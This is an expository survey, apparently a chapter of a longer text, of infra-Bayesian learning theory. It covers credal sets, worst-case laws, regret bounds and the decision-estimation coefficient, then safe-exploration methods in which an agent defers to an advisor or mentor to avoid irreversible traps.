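A hypothesis that leaves part of the world open needs a kind of uncertainty without exact probabilities. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. For either urn, people usually put the same value on a bet that pays $100 for red as on one that pays $100 for black, but they value the bets on the second urn less. No probability of red explains this, because under any probability the two bets on the second urn should together be worth $100, the same as the two on the first.

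A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. For the second urn, it might contain every distribution that gives red a probability from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent that values each bet by the worst case in the set will pay up to $40 for a bet on either colour. For the first urn, the set contains only the distribution that gives red a probability of 0.5, so each bet is worth $50.

A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set contains its limit points. Requiring both properties loses no generality, because adding mixtures and limits to a set never changes the worst-case expected reward.

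### Laws and the worst case

A *law* is a hypothesis that uses credal sets in place of single distributions. For a bandit, a law assigns a credal set to each action. One law might say that lever 1 gives seeds with a probability of at least 0.6, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. Within these limits, the probabilities can change from turn to turn and depend on the whole history. An environment obeys the law if its probabilities always stay within the limits.

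Kosoy gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights. The residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, but the split depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights. A law can specify the expected total without specifying the split.

Laws can also have hidden states. We get such a law by replacing the transition probabilities of a POMDP with credal sets.

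The agent judges a policy by the worst environment that obeys the law. It is convenient to imagine an adversary, whom researchers call Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks this environment. The expected loss of policy π under law Θ is then

E(π, Θ, γ) = max E(π, e, γ), with the maximum over all environments e that obey Θ,

and its regret is

Reg(π, Θ, γ) = E(π, Θ, γ) − min E(π′, Θ, γ), with the minimum over all policies π′.

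In the example with two levers, the worst-case loss is 0.4 on lever 1 and 0.7 on lever 2. The best policy is to stay on lever 1, although lever 2 may well be better in the true environment.

A class of laws is learnable if one family of policies has regret tending to 0 under every law in the class as γ tends to 1. The theorems about countable classes and Bayes-optimal policies also hold for laws, with the same proofs. Traps also remain a problem, because an ordinary environment is a law whose credal sets have one member each. X-heaven and Y-heaven are therefore laws, and no learnable class contains both.

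### What the agent is guaranteed

Suppose the policies πᵧ learn a class of laws, and the true environment e obeys a law Θ in that class. Then

E(πᵧ, e, γ) ≤ E(πᵧ, Θ, γ) = min E(π′, Θ, γ) + Reg(πᵧ, Θ, γ).

The inequality holds because e is one of the environments Murphy can choose, and the equation is the definition of regret. As γ tends to 1, the last term vanishes, so in the long run the agent's loss is at most the lowest loss that any policy could have guaranteed under Θ.

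An environment usually obeys several laws at once. As Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, the guarantee holds for each of them, so the agent gets the strongest bound that any of them gives. In the earlier example, a bird committed to lever 1, which gives seeds only on even turns, although lever 2 gives seeds 90% of the time. The bird's environment obeys the law "lever 2 gives seeds with a probability of at least 0.9". A bird that learns a class containing this law has a loss of at most 0.1 in the long run. If the class also contains the law "lever 1 gives seeds on even turns, and lever 2 at least 90% of the time", the bound falls to 0.05, because the bird can use lever 1 on even turns and lever 2 on odd turns.

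These guarantees compare the agent's loss with the best worst-case loss, not with the loss of the best policy for the true environment. They can therefore be weak. Every environment obeys the law that rules nothing out, and that law usually guarantees almost nothing. But good guarantees against stricter benchmarks can be unattainable. Appel and Kosoy cite a result that, in MDPs with credal sets, regret relative to the best choice in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

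### Which classes of laws are learnable?

Any class of bandits with credal sets and finitely many actions is learnable, but explore-then-commit can fail to learn it. Suppose lever 1 gives seeds at least half the time and lever 2 is unconstrained. Murphy can make lever 2 give seeds on every trial while the bird is exploring, then never again once the bird commits to it.

A bird can avoid this by choosing the lever with the lowest average loss so far, except on a small share of turns, shrinking toward zero, when it tries the others. If lever 2 gives seeds for 1,000 turns and then stops, the bird stays on it for roughly another 1,000 turns, until its average loss there reaches 0.5. Over these 2,000 turns, the bird has lost no more than it might have lost on lever 1.

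The general proof uses the same idea. Let a be the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss per turn under the true law, and let c be that loss. The agent never stops trying a, so by a version of the law of large numbers Murphy can't keep the average loss on a noticeably above c. If b is any other action, then on the last turn when the agent chose b for its good record rather than as a trial, the average loss on b was no higher than on a, so it was at most about c. Later trials of b are too rare to matter. The average loss on each frequently used action is therefore at most about c in the long run, and so is the agent's overall average.

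Finite communicating processes with credal sets are also learnable. "Communicating" now means that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whichever of the options allowed by the law Murphy chooses. Like the learnability theorem for ordinary POMDPs, this result applies to a single life without resets, but it gives no bound on how quickly the agent learns.

### How a partial law rules out the square-free failure

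In the square-free failure, an agent had learned every finite communicating POMDP but still played Y forever when it observed a 1 on every square-free turn and a 0 on all others. To see what difference laws make, we can use the losses from the Morse code example, where observation 1 has a loss of 10, action Y has a loss of 1, and observation 0 and action X have no loss.

A simple law describes much of this sequence: every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and the other bits can be either 0 or 1. Tracking these positions requires only a counter that cycles through 36 values.

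Under this law, Murphy can produce a 1 on every turn that isn't a multiple of 4 or 9. These are 1 − 1/4 − 1/9 + 1/36 = 2/3 of all turns, so an agent that always plays X loses up to 6.67 per turn. If Murphy produces the square-free sequence instead, the share of 1s is 6/π², or about 0.608. This lowers the agent's loss from 1s by about 0.059 × 10 = 0.59 per turn, but the agent now plays Y and loses an extra 1 per turn. Its total loss is 7.08 per turn, so its regret under the law stays at about 0.41. An agent that learns a class containing this law can't fail this way.

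However, an agent that plays Y on half of the turns in the square-free world loses only 6.58 per turn, which is within the guarantee. Laws that fix more of the zeros leave less room:

| Turns on which the law requires a 0 | Settings of the clock | Guaranteed loss per turn | Largest share of turns on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | 7.50 | no limit |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 36 | 6.67 | 59% |
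| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 900 | 6.40 | 32% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 44,100 | 6.27 | 19% |

If the class contains all laws of this kind, the share of turns on Y has to tend to 0.

### Where the 010101… failure survives

This protection is missing if no law in the class describes enough of the sequence. Suppose each law only requires the probability of observation 1 to be between a and b on every turn, for both actions. The agent again plays Y until its observations deviate from the pattern 010101…, and X from then on.

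To keep the pattern going for two more turns, Murphy must produce a 0 on one of them, giving up as much as 10b to gain at most 2 from the agent's turns on Y. This isn't worth it if b is above 0.2, and if b is below 0.2, the pattern soon breaks because it needs a 1 on every second turn. The policy therefore adds only a little over two turns' worth of Y to the agent's worst-case lifetime loss under every law in the class, so its regret vanishes.

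In a world that produces 010101…, the agent plays Y forever and loses 6 per turn on average, although it could have lost 5. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the probability of a 1 alternates between 0 and 1. The only true law in the class is therefore the one with no limits, which allows a loss of 10 per turn.

The class of all bandits with credal sets has the same gap. To learn that class, the agent also has to try X occasionally while the pattern lasts, and switch to a proper learning algorithm when the pattern breaks. A law with a two-setting clock would close the gap for this sequence, but not for others that the class describes badly. Nobody knows whether a class of laws that fits into a realistic agent can adequately describe every environment the agent is likely to meet.

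The false promises in Morse code can still mislead a Bayes-optimal agent too, if its prior favours laws under which Murphy has to keep the promises and gives little weight to any other law that would explain the messages.

### Good luck and the hot stove

The guarantee limits the agent's total loss, so unexpected good luck in one part of its life can offset foolish behaviour in another. Suppose the agent has learned the law that touching a hot stove adds 1 to its loss, while everything else can add up to 10 per turn. It adopts the rule of touching the stove whenever its other losses since the last touch have been at least 2 below the worst case. Murphy would have to reduce those other losses by at least 2 to add 1 through the stove, so the rule doesn't increase the worst-case loss, and the agent's regret under the law is 0. But if its other losses are only 4 per turn, the agent touches the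 stove on every turn.

Kosoy agrees that low regret doesn't exclude this behaviour, but replies that natural algorithms wouldn't show it. An algorithm like UCRL2 has no reason to touch the stove unless touching it is beneficial under some plausible hypothesis. This assumes that the algorithm picks a sensible policy from those that are optimal in the worst case. The foolish rule is also optimal in the worst case, because it departs from the sensible policy only after luck that Murphy would never allow.

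A formal requirement that excludes the foolish rule would be better, and Kosoy has tried to find one. The obvious candidate is too weak. It requires the agent's policy to stay optimal under at least some more detailed law, even after Murphy has been kinder than necessary. Suppose observation q incurs a loss of 1, observation p incurs none, and action b incurs 0.1 more than action a. If nothing is known about the environment, playing b after each p looks foolish. But the requirement permits it, because under a more detailed law b might bring about another p and so be the right choice. We could exclude such laws by assuming that the observations don't depend on the agent's actions, but Kosoy isn't sure that the resulting requirement is consistent.

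Kosoy tentatively concludes that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally. It can never fully learn that the stove always burns, since touching it might have some useful effect elsewhere. The original objection is about an agent that has already learned that the stove burns, so it differs from the point that any agent that explores will burn its hand a few times. In that example, the guarantee fails because of good luck that has nothing to do with stoves.

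### Can a law limit the average loss?

One proposed remedy is to add laws of the form "touching the stove adds a loss of 1, and all other losses average at most c per turn", for many values of c. If the class has such a law for every multiple of 0.1, and the agent's other losses average 3.95, the law with c = 4 is true. The agent can then touch the stove on at most 5% of turns in the long run.

The words "on average" cause the difficulty, because a law that sets a fixed window, such as a total loss of at most 400 in every 100 turns, can fail even when the average loss is low. Suppose the environment alternates between stretches in which the other losses are 0 and stretches in which they are 8, and each stretch is longer than the one before. Some later stretch of bad turns will fill any fixed window, so every law with c below 8 is eventually false. The average loss may still be only 4, which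 leaves the agent free to touch the stove on every turn.

A law that instead limited the discounted average over the agent's whole life would depend on γ, but learnability requires each hypothesis to stay the same as γ tends to 1.

A different law that depends on γ can keep the agent's regret from shrinking as its horizon grows. Suppose that the loss is 0.5 per turn if the agent leaves the stove alone and 1 if it touches it. Under one law, these losses never change. Under another, the stove turns things to gold after the agent has touched it 1/(2(1 − γ)) times, and the loss is 0 from then on. The agent has to spend half of its horizon touching the stove to find out which law is true. If it does and there is no gold, its regret is about 0.20. If it never touches the stove and there would have been gold, its regret is about 0.11. Even if it chooses between these plans at random, its regret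 is at least about 0.07 under one of the laws. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the required number of touches grows with it.

If the number of touches were fixed at 10,000, the loss from the test would become negligible as γ tends to 1, and the agent could learn both laws.

### How quickly can an agent learn a law?

The learnability theorems don't establish how long learning takes, but Kosoy gives a rate for bandits that may have infinitely many arms, as in the traffic-light example. In these bandits, each law consists of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy, such as one that fixes the expected total number of trips.

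The algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of laws that still fit the evidence. It picks the law with the highest worst-case reward and plays the best arm for that law repeatedly, until the average outcome can rule out a substantial part of the set. If the outcomes never contradict the chosen law, the agent may never find out whether that law is true, but it doesn't need to, because its reward is then about as high as it would expect under that law.

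Up to logarithmic factors, IUCB's regret over N turns grows as √N times a factor that depends on the number of unknown parameters and the geometry of the constraints. If the best arm's worst case beats the best case of every other arm by a fixed margin under every law, regret grows only as log N.

With infinitely many arms, inequalities can be much harder to learn than equations. Kosoy constructs a family of laws, one for each direction in D-dimensional space, that come close to being simple inequalities. For this family, regret can't grow more slowly than about

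N^((D−3)/(D−1)).

With 21 dimensions, this is N^0.9. For a million turns, that is about 250,000, compared with 1,000 for √N, ignoring constants. Murphy can make the agent fall short by a small amount ε on a turn while ruling out only the directions within an angle of roughly √ε of the one the agent was relying on. It takes about ε^(−(D−1)/2) patches of that size to cover all directions, so Murphy can do this for about that many turns.

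### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy ask more generally which classes of laws an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. Their answer uses the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC), which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary models. It measures how well an agent can earn reward while gathering information.

Start with a reference model, which represents the agent's current predictions. Suppose the agent picks its action at random from a distribution p. Some models predict almost the same observations as the reference for the actions that p makes likely. The agent can't distinguish them by acting this way, so it should at least have low regret under all of them. The DEC is the highest regret under such models if the agent chooses p as well as possible:

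dec(ε) = min over p of max over M of the regret of p under M,

where M runs over the models whose average squared distance from the reference is at most ε². The distance here is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no observation in common.

For example, suppose two levers each give seeds half the time in the reference model, and in every other model one lever is better by a small amount Δ. If the agent chooses between the levers by tossing a coin, the average squared distance is about Δ²/4, so the agent can't distinguish models with Δ up to 2ε. In those models it picks the worse lever half the time, so its regret per turn is at most about ε.

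A safe with a million possible codes is much worse. Suppose the agent enters one code per round and gets a reward only if the code is correct. In the reference model, no code works. No matter how the agent spreads its guesses, there is some code it tries with a probability of at most one in a million. The model in which that code works has an average squared distance of at most one in a million from the reference model, but the agent's regret in it is almost 1. The DEC therefore stays near 1 until ε falls below 0.001.

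To extend the DEC to laws, Appel and Kosoy change the distance. A law counts as close to the reference if the reference's predictions lie in or near the law's credal sets, since Murphy could then produce them under that law. They also replace the sharp limit of ε² with a gradual one. Over T rounds, their algorithm has a regret of at most

2T·dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total error of the agent's predictions, α limits how much they overestimate its reward in total, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε and the other terms are small, regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

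The predictions come from a kind of prediction market. Each law has a bettor, who bets against the market whenever the market's odds conflict with that law. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a law is true and the odds keep conflicting with it, its bettor keeps winning on average. But no bettor can own more than the total wealth, so the total conflict is limited. With a million laws and δ = 1%, β is only about 19, however long the agent runs.

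Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. A true law alone can't prevent such overestimates. Suppose an arm's reward is at least 0.7 according to a true law, and is actually 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 is too high but never conflicts with this law.

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound on regret. If the DEC shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c, for any c < 1, on all laws in the class. If the DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and accurate enough predictions are possible, their algorithm does so for some c < 1. The upper and lower bounds don't match, so the best exponent remains unknown in general. Still, this result is stronger than learnability alone because it concerns a single rate for the whole class.

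For the linear laws that IUCB learns, the new bound grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters instead of its square. For MDPs with credal sets and resets, regret over T episodes grows as √T, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work. But the new bound depends more strongly on the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, it becomes smaller than the earlier bound only after about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming the same scale of rewards. The algorithm also isn't computationally efficient.

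### Which laws can an agent learn in a reasonable time?

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for one class of laws. In this class, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each law is a set of linear equations that connect the arm with the expected outcome. The algorithm's regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than √T, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits. They also show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

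Their definition of an efficient algorithm requires regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. If only the average regret per turn had to go to zero, the definition would exclude almost nothing. An agent could use a very slow algorithm and put off each long computation until it had lived long enough for the running time to count as polynomial in its age. So we can infer little about computing time from learnability alone, even if we require polynomial-time algorithms.

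A simpler version of the algorithm shows how little of a law the agent needs to know. It keeps a set of expected outcomes that it has reason to think possible for each arm. At first this set is too small. The agent plays in blocks of n turns and uses one arm throughout each block:

1. If there is an arm for which the set contains no possible outcome, the agent plays that arm. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the best worst case within the set.
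2. At the end of the block, it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the set, it enlarges the set to include it.

Because the set leaves out some bad outcomes that the law allows, the agent is too optimistic about its arms. If Murphy produces one of those outcomes, the agent adds it to the set. If Murphy never does, the agent doesn't need to know about it. The number of enlargements grows only as log n, and random noise shifts the set by about 1/√n. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret is therefore about

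n + T/√n,

which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million turns, this means blocks of 10,000 turns and a regret of about 20,000, ignoring constants.

These rates apply to bandits and to episodes with resets, but not to an agent with a single life whose actions have lasting effects. For such an agent, the theorem about communicating processes gives only a guarantee in the limit, with no rate.

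### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. It can either average hypotheses with prior weights, as a Bayesian agent does, or keep them side by side without weights and act on the worst case.

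Updating is harder than in the Bayesian case. If the agent only conditions each distribution on what it has observed, it may abandon a plan that was originally optimal in the worst case. Aryal and colleagues' agent therefore stores a weight and a fixed bonus with each distribution. The bonus records what the plan would have earned if the observations had been different. For example, suppose the probability that a coin lands heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the plan would have earned 1 on tails. After heads, the agent stores the first distribution with a weight of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.2, and the second with a weight of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.8, before rescaling them. The agent can leave out any distribution that is never the worst case, and often needs to store only a few.

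Aryal and colleagues report that the agent has lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with uncertainty of the second kind. We would expect this, since the agent chooses actions based on their worst case and a Bayesian agent doesn't.

Aryal and colleagues also test their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or together with another box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. A standard environment responds only to actions, so it can't directly represent a predictor that responds to the player's policy. They report that their agent chooses the strategy with the highest reward. But because the agent handles only problems without states, these experiments don't test how it would learn when its actions have lasting consequences.

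## How can an agent be kept from irreversible mistakes while it learns?

If one button leads to heaven and another to hell, an agent can't safely find out which is which by trying them, so it has to get that knowledge from somewhere else. Several theorems show what an agent can achieve if it can ask a mentor. Some researchers hope instead to assume that the world gives enough warning before it becomes dangerous, but this idea hasn't yet led to a theorem.

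### Delegating doubtful actions

In delegative reinforcement learning, the setting of Kosoy's 2019 paper, the agent has an extra action that lets an advisor act for that turn. The advisor's action affects the world just as the agent's own would. The agent sees the advisor's action and the next state.

The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses. Each one pairs an MDP with a rule that gives the advisor's probability of taking each action in each state. All the MDPs have the same finite sets of states and actions, and the agent knows the reward of every state. Under each hypothesis, the advisor must be *ε-sane*, which means that in every state

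- the advisor never takes an action that is a trap, and
- the advisor takes an action that is optimal for long horizons with a probability above ε.

Such an advisor can still perform very poorly. A bandit has no traps, so an advisor who picks among ten levers at random is sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would never reduce its regret, so the agent has to find the best lever itself.

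Kosoy's algorithm gives all N hypotheses the same initial probability and divides the agent's life into intervals of m turns:

1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and adopts the best policy for it, as in Thompson sampling.
2. On each turn, it looks at the action this policy recommends. If every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
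3. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the one it was following, it takes any action that passes the test in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegates when no action does.

If the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes the test is one the real advisor sometimes takes. The advisor never takes an action that is a trap, so the agent can avoid traps without finding out what they lead to.

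In the two-button example, one hypothesis pairs X-heaven with an advisor who presses X, and the other pairs Y-heaven with an advisor who presses Y. Neither button passes the test, so the agent delegates, and the advisor presses the right one. This shows the agent which button is correct, as the lamp did in the earlier example. The class is learnable because it leaves out every pair in which the advisor might press the wrong button.

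The agent still takes some risk, because it may discard the true hypothesis. The probability of this is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% for ten hypotheses and η = 0.001. But if the agent never discarded anything, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could make it delegate again and again.

### How often the agent asks, and what it loses

Each delegation gives the agent information. If it delegates because an action failed the test, hypotheses with total probability at least η imply that the advisor never takes that action, while under the hypothesis the agent is following, the advisor takes it with probability above ε. Watching the advisor therefore provides expected information at least proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty over N hypotheses is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N/(ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this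 bound is about 23,000, ignoring constants.

Let A be the number of actions, and let B be roughly how many turns' worth of reward a non-fatal mistake can lose, averaged over the hypotheses. Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, also averaged over the hypotheses, is at most a constant times

ηN + B/m + √((1 − γ)·m·ln N/η) + (1 − γ)·m·ln N·(1/ε + A)/η².

The term ηN accounts for the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The term B/m arises because each interval can leave the agent in a less favourable state than the best policy would have. The square-root term is the loss from following policies for false hypotheses until the results show that those hypotheses are wrong. The remaining term comes from delegation, since a single mediocre action by the advisor can ruin the rest of an interval.

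A smaller η reduces the risk of discarding the truth but makes the agent delegate more. Longer intervals reduce B/m but increase the loss from each false hypothesis. If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and m grows at the inverse rate, all four terms shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4). The regret under any single hypothesis is then at most a constant times

[(1 − γ)·N⁶·ln N·(1/ε + A)·(B + 1)]^(1/4).

The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires only about ten times as many delegations.

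The bound is useful only over extremely long horizons. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and B = 9, the bound falls to 1% at a horizon of about 3 × 10¹⁶ turns, if its constant is 1. Doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies that horizon by about 80.

### Can the advisor stay sane?

The advisor has to be sane in every state, including states that only the agent would have brought about. A critic of Kosoy's research agenda pointed out in 2018 that this is a demanding requirement. If the agent hands over control halfway through building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors may do something disastrous, even if they act sensibly when left alone.

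Kosoy answers that the advisor could keep a diary explaining the reasoning behind each action, and the diary would count as part of the environment. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works. An agent that takes only actions the advisor might take would therefore have to write such an explanation before building a reactor. The idea has not been worked out formally, and it assumes that the advisor can tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one.

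### Asking for help in an infinite world

Plaut and colleagues drop both the list of hypotheses and the finite set of states. They argue that a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't ask about each one. In their model, a state is a point in n-dimensional space. The coordinates might be, for example, the size and density of a spot on an X-ray. Before acting, the agent can ask what the mentor would do in the current state. It never observes its rewards, and the world never resets.

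Regret is the mentor's expected total reward over T turns minus the agent's, when each acts separately from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret is T − 1.

To learn from a mentor in states it has never seen, the agent needs some link between states. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*. If the mentor would take action a in state s′, then taking a in another state s changes the probabilities of the next state by at most

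L · (distance between s and s′),

compared with what the mentor would do in s. Here L is a fixed number that the agent doesn't have to know. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, for instance, probably call for similar treatment. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption holds only for a description of the states that puts these two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need the description itself, but it does need to measure how far it is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about. Without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is provably impossible, even if the mentor's policy is simple.

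The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Policies of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some fixed size" are simple enough if the next state is always somewhat random. If an adversary could choose each spot exactly, it could always pick a size between the largest spot the mentor is known to leave alone and the smallest one the mentor is known to operate on, and the agent could keep guessing wrong forever.

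On each turn, the agent predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers. It then looks for a state within distance ε of the current one in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If it finds one, it follows its prediction. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. On a small random share of turns, it also asks in order to check its prediction.

### Why a few wrong predictions are harmless

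With one dimension and a million turns, Plaut and colleagues set ε to 0.001 and have the agent make about 32,000 random checks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent then acts on about 32 wrong predictions in its whole life. Each time, it copies something the mentor did in a state at most 0.001 away, which shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.001·L, so the total shift is at most about 0.032·L. As the horizon grows, the agent acts on more wrong predictions, but ε shrinks faster, so the total shift tends to 0.

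To turn this into a bound on regret, the proof splits regret in two. Let mₜ be the mentor's state on turn t, sₜ the agent's state, aₜ the agent's action, π the mentor's policy and r the reward. Then

regret = E[ Σ r(mₜ, π(mₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ] + E[ Σ r(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The left brackets contain the *state-based* regret, which compares how well the mentor would do in the two sequences of states. The right brackets contain the *action-based* regret, which compares the agent's actions with the mentor's in the agent's states. If the agent is already in hell, all of the regret is state-based.

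The state-based and action-based parts of the regret both use only the rewards of single turns, whereas the value G lost by an action counts the whole future loss on the turn of the mistake. If the wrong predictions shift the probabilities by D in total, the agent's chance of being in any given set of states on any later turn differs from the mentor's by at most D. The state-based regret is then at most about D per turn, or T·D over T turns. The action-based regret is small because the agent makes few wrong predictions.

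Both the regret and the number of queries grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The table shows what this means per turn.

| Dimensions | Regret per turn, and share of turns with a query, at a million turns | Turns needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The rate is slow because the agent has to ask enough questions to cover an n-dimensional space, not because the environment contains traps. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier regret bound has the same exponent, though it is for infinite MDPs in which every error is recoverable.

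Unlike Kosoy's theorem, this result doesn't require a finite world or a Bayesian calculation over a list of hypotheses, and it holds however bad the mentor is. But its guarantee is weaker, because it compares the agent with the mentor instead of the best policy. If the mentor presses the button to hell, the agent can do the same and have no regret. This agent sees no rewards, so it can't tell when the mentor is wrong, whereas Kosoy's agent can learn to do much better than its advisor.

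The algorithm also relies on a perfect measure of distance. In practice, the agent must recognise every unfamiliar situation, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

### Letting the mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called *Mentee* as an alternative to asymptotically optimal agents. Its hypotheses include all computable environments, not just MDPs. It also has a list of possible policies for the mentor, which must include the mentor's true policy.

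On most turns, Mentee maximises its expected discounted reward according to its current beliefs. It never explores by itself. On the other turns, it lets the mentor choose the action, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. It considers bursts of every length m and calculates how much m turns under the mentor's control would change its beliefs on average. The probability of deferring is

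Σ Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min(1, η·I(m, k)/m), with the sums running over m = 1, 2, 3, … and k = 0, …, m − 1,

where I(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k turns ago, from a burst of m turns, and η is now a constant that sets how readily it defers. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1. Bursts of one turn have half of the total weight and bursts of two turns a sixth. The formula includes bursts that could have started a few turns ago, which gives a promising burst some chance of running to its end.

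Cohen and colleagues prove two results that hold with probability 1 for any discount with a bounded horizon, such as geometric discounting. The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor tends to 0. Mentee's value from turn t onwards is also at least what the mentor's would be from the same position, minus an error that tends to 0 as t grows.

The proof relies on Mentee starting with finite uncertainty. If it kept deferring to the mentor with a probability above some fixed level, it would gain infinite information, which is impossible. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict the results of the mentor's policy. It also learns to predict the results of its own policy, so if the mentor's were noticeably better, Mentee would see this and change its behaviour.

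Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee starts from wherever Mentee is, so a Mentee already in hell satisfies it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee might generalise badly and destroy itself while trying to maximise reward.

Mentee's prior makes an irreversible mistake more likely than it needs to be. The prior treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so when the mentor walks around a pit a hundred times, Mentee learns something about the mentor but nothing about the pit. It may still jump in if its other beliefs suggest there might be a reward at the bottom. Delegative reinforcement learning avoids this problem because each of its hypotheses links the advisor's choices to what is safe.

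### A test in a small world with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Some cells, all at least five moves from the start, contained dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 on every turn from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

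Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor. It also earned more than a Thompson sampler and two agents that explore to gain information, Inq and BayesExp. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of turns, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

The comparison with the other agents is uneven because they had no mentor. The comparison with the mentor is more informative because it shows that an agent can learn to collect rewards from a teacher who knows only what to avoid. But Mentee's list of possible mentors consisted of policies that choose at random among some of the four directions in each cell, which suited this mentor very well. Mentee's prior also gave each unseen cell a 25% chance of being a trap, so stepping into one looked like a bad idea from the start. An agent with a less suitable prior could do worse.

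One alternative is a mentor who watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, since the agent can then do everything else itself. But people avoid many dangerous courses of action only because they are too complicated and unfamiliar to occur to them. A mentor might therefore never take such a course but still fail to stop an agent that did.

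### Where did the mentor's knowledge come from?

Cohen and colleagues compare their approach to the way parents raise children. Parents keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. Kosoy draws the same comparison but adds that it only moves the problem to an earlier stage. The parents learned from their own parents, and evolution supplied some knowledge through genes, but at some point somebody or something must have avoided the traps without a mentor.

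Kosoy's tentative explanation is that humanity lives in a fairly favourable world, where one person or a small group can rarely lead the whole species into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. Human history would then be roughly like episodic learning, with each life as an episode.

To make this more precise, Kosoy imagines a series of learners, each more powerful than the one before, such as evolution, then humanity, then a small group of people. The weakest learner rarely falls into traps, and each later learner also rarely does, provided it starts with what the previous one has observed. Each new "layer of reality" is therefore safe to explore for a learner that knows the earlier layers. Kosoy's evidence is that in billions of years evolution never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because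 nobody would be alive to observe it if evolution had produced one.

A related proposal limits how far the agent may depart from a baseline policy known to be fairly safe. Suppose the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of ever entering a trap, and the agent's policy makes no course of events more than 1,000 times as likely as the baseline does. The agent's chance of entering a trap is then at most one in 1,000.

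Plaut and colleagues also want agents that can be cautious without a mentor, and suggest that agents could learn caution from experiences that are bad but not fatal. For example, someone who has had serious food poisoning will be more careful with food afterwards. Learning this way also requires a world in which warnings come before disasters.

### Should we give up guarantees for each environment?

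The critic who gave the reactor example doubted that our world is favourable in this sense, because some dangers have to be handled correctly at the first attempt. Countries have avoided nuclear war by reasoning about it rather than by trial and error. Banning CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took more scientific and political knowledge than one person could have discovered in a lifetime. Most species have died out, and a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would be unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild.

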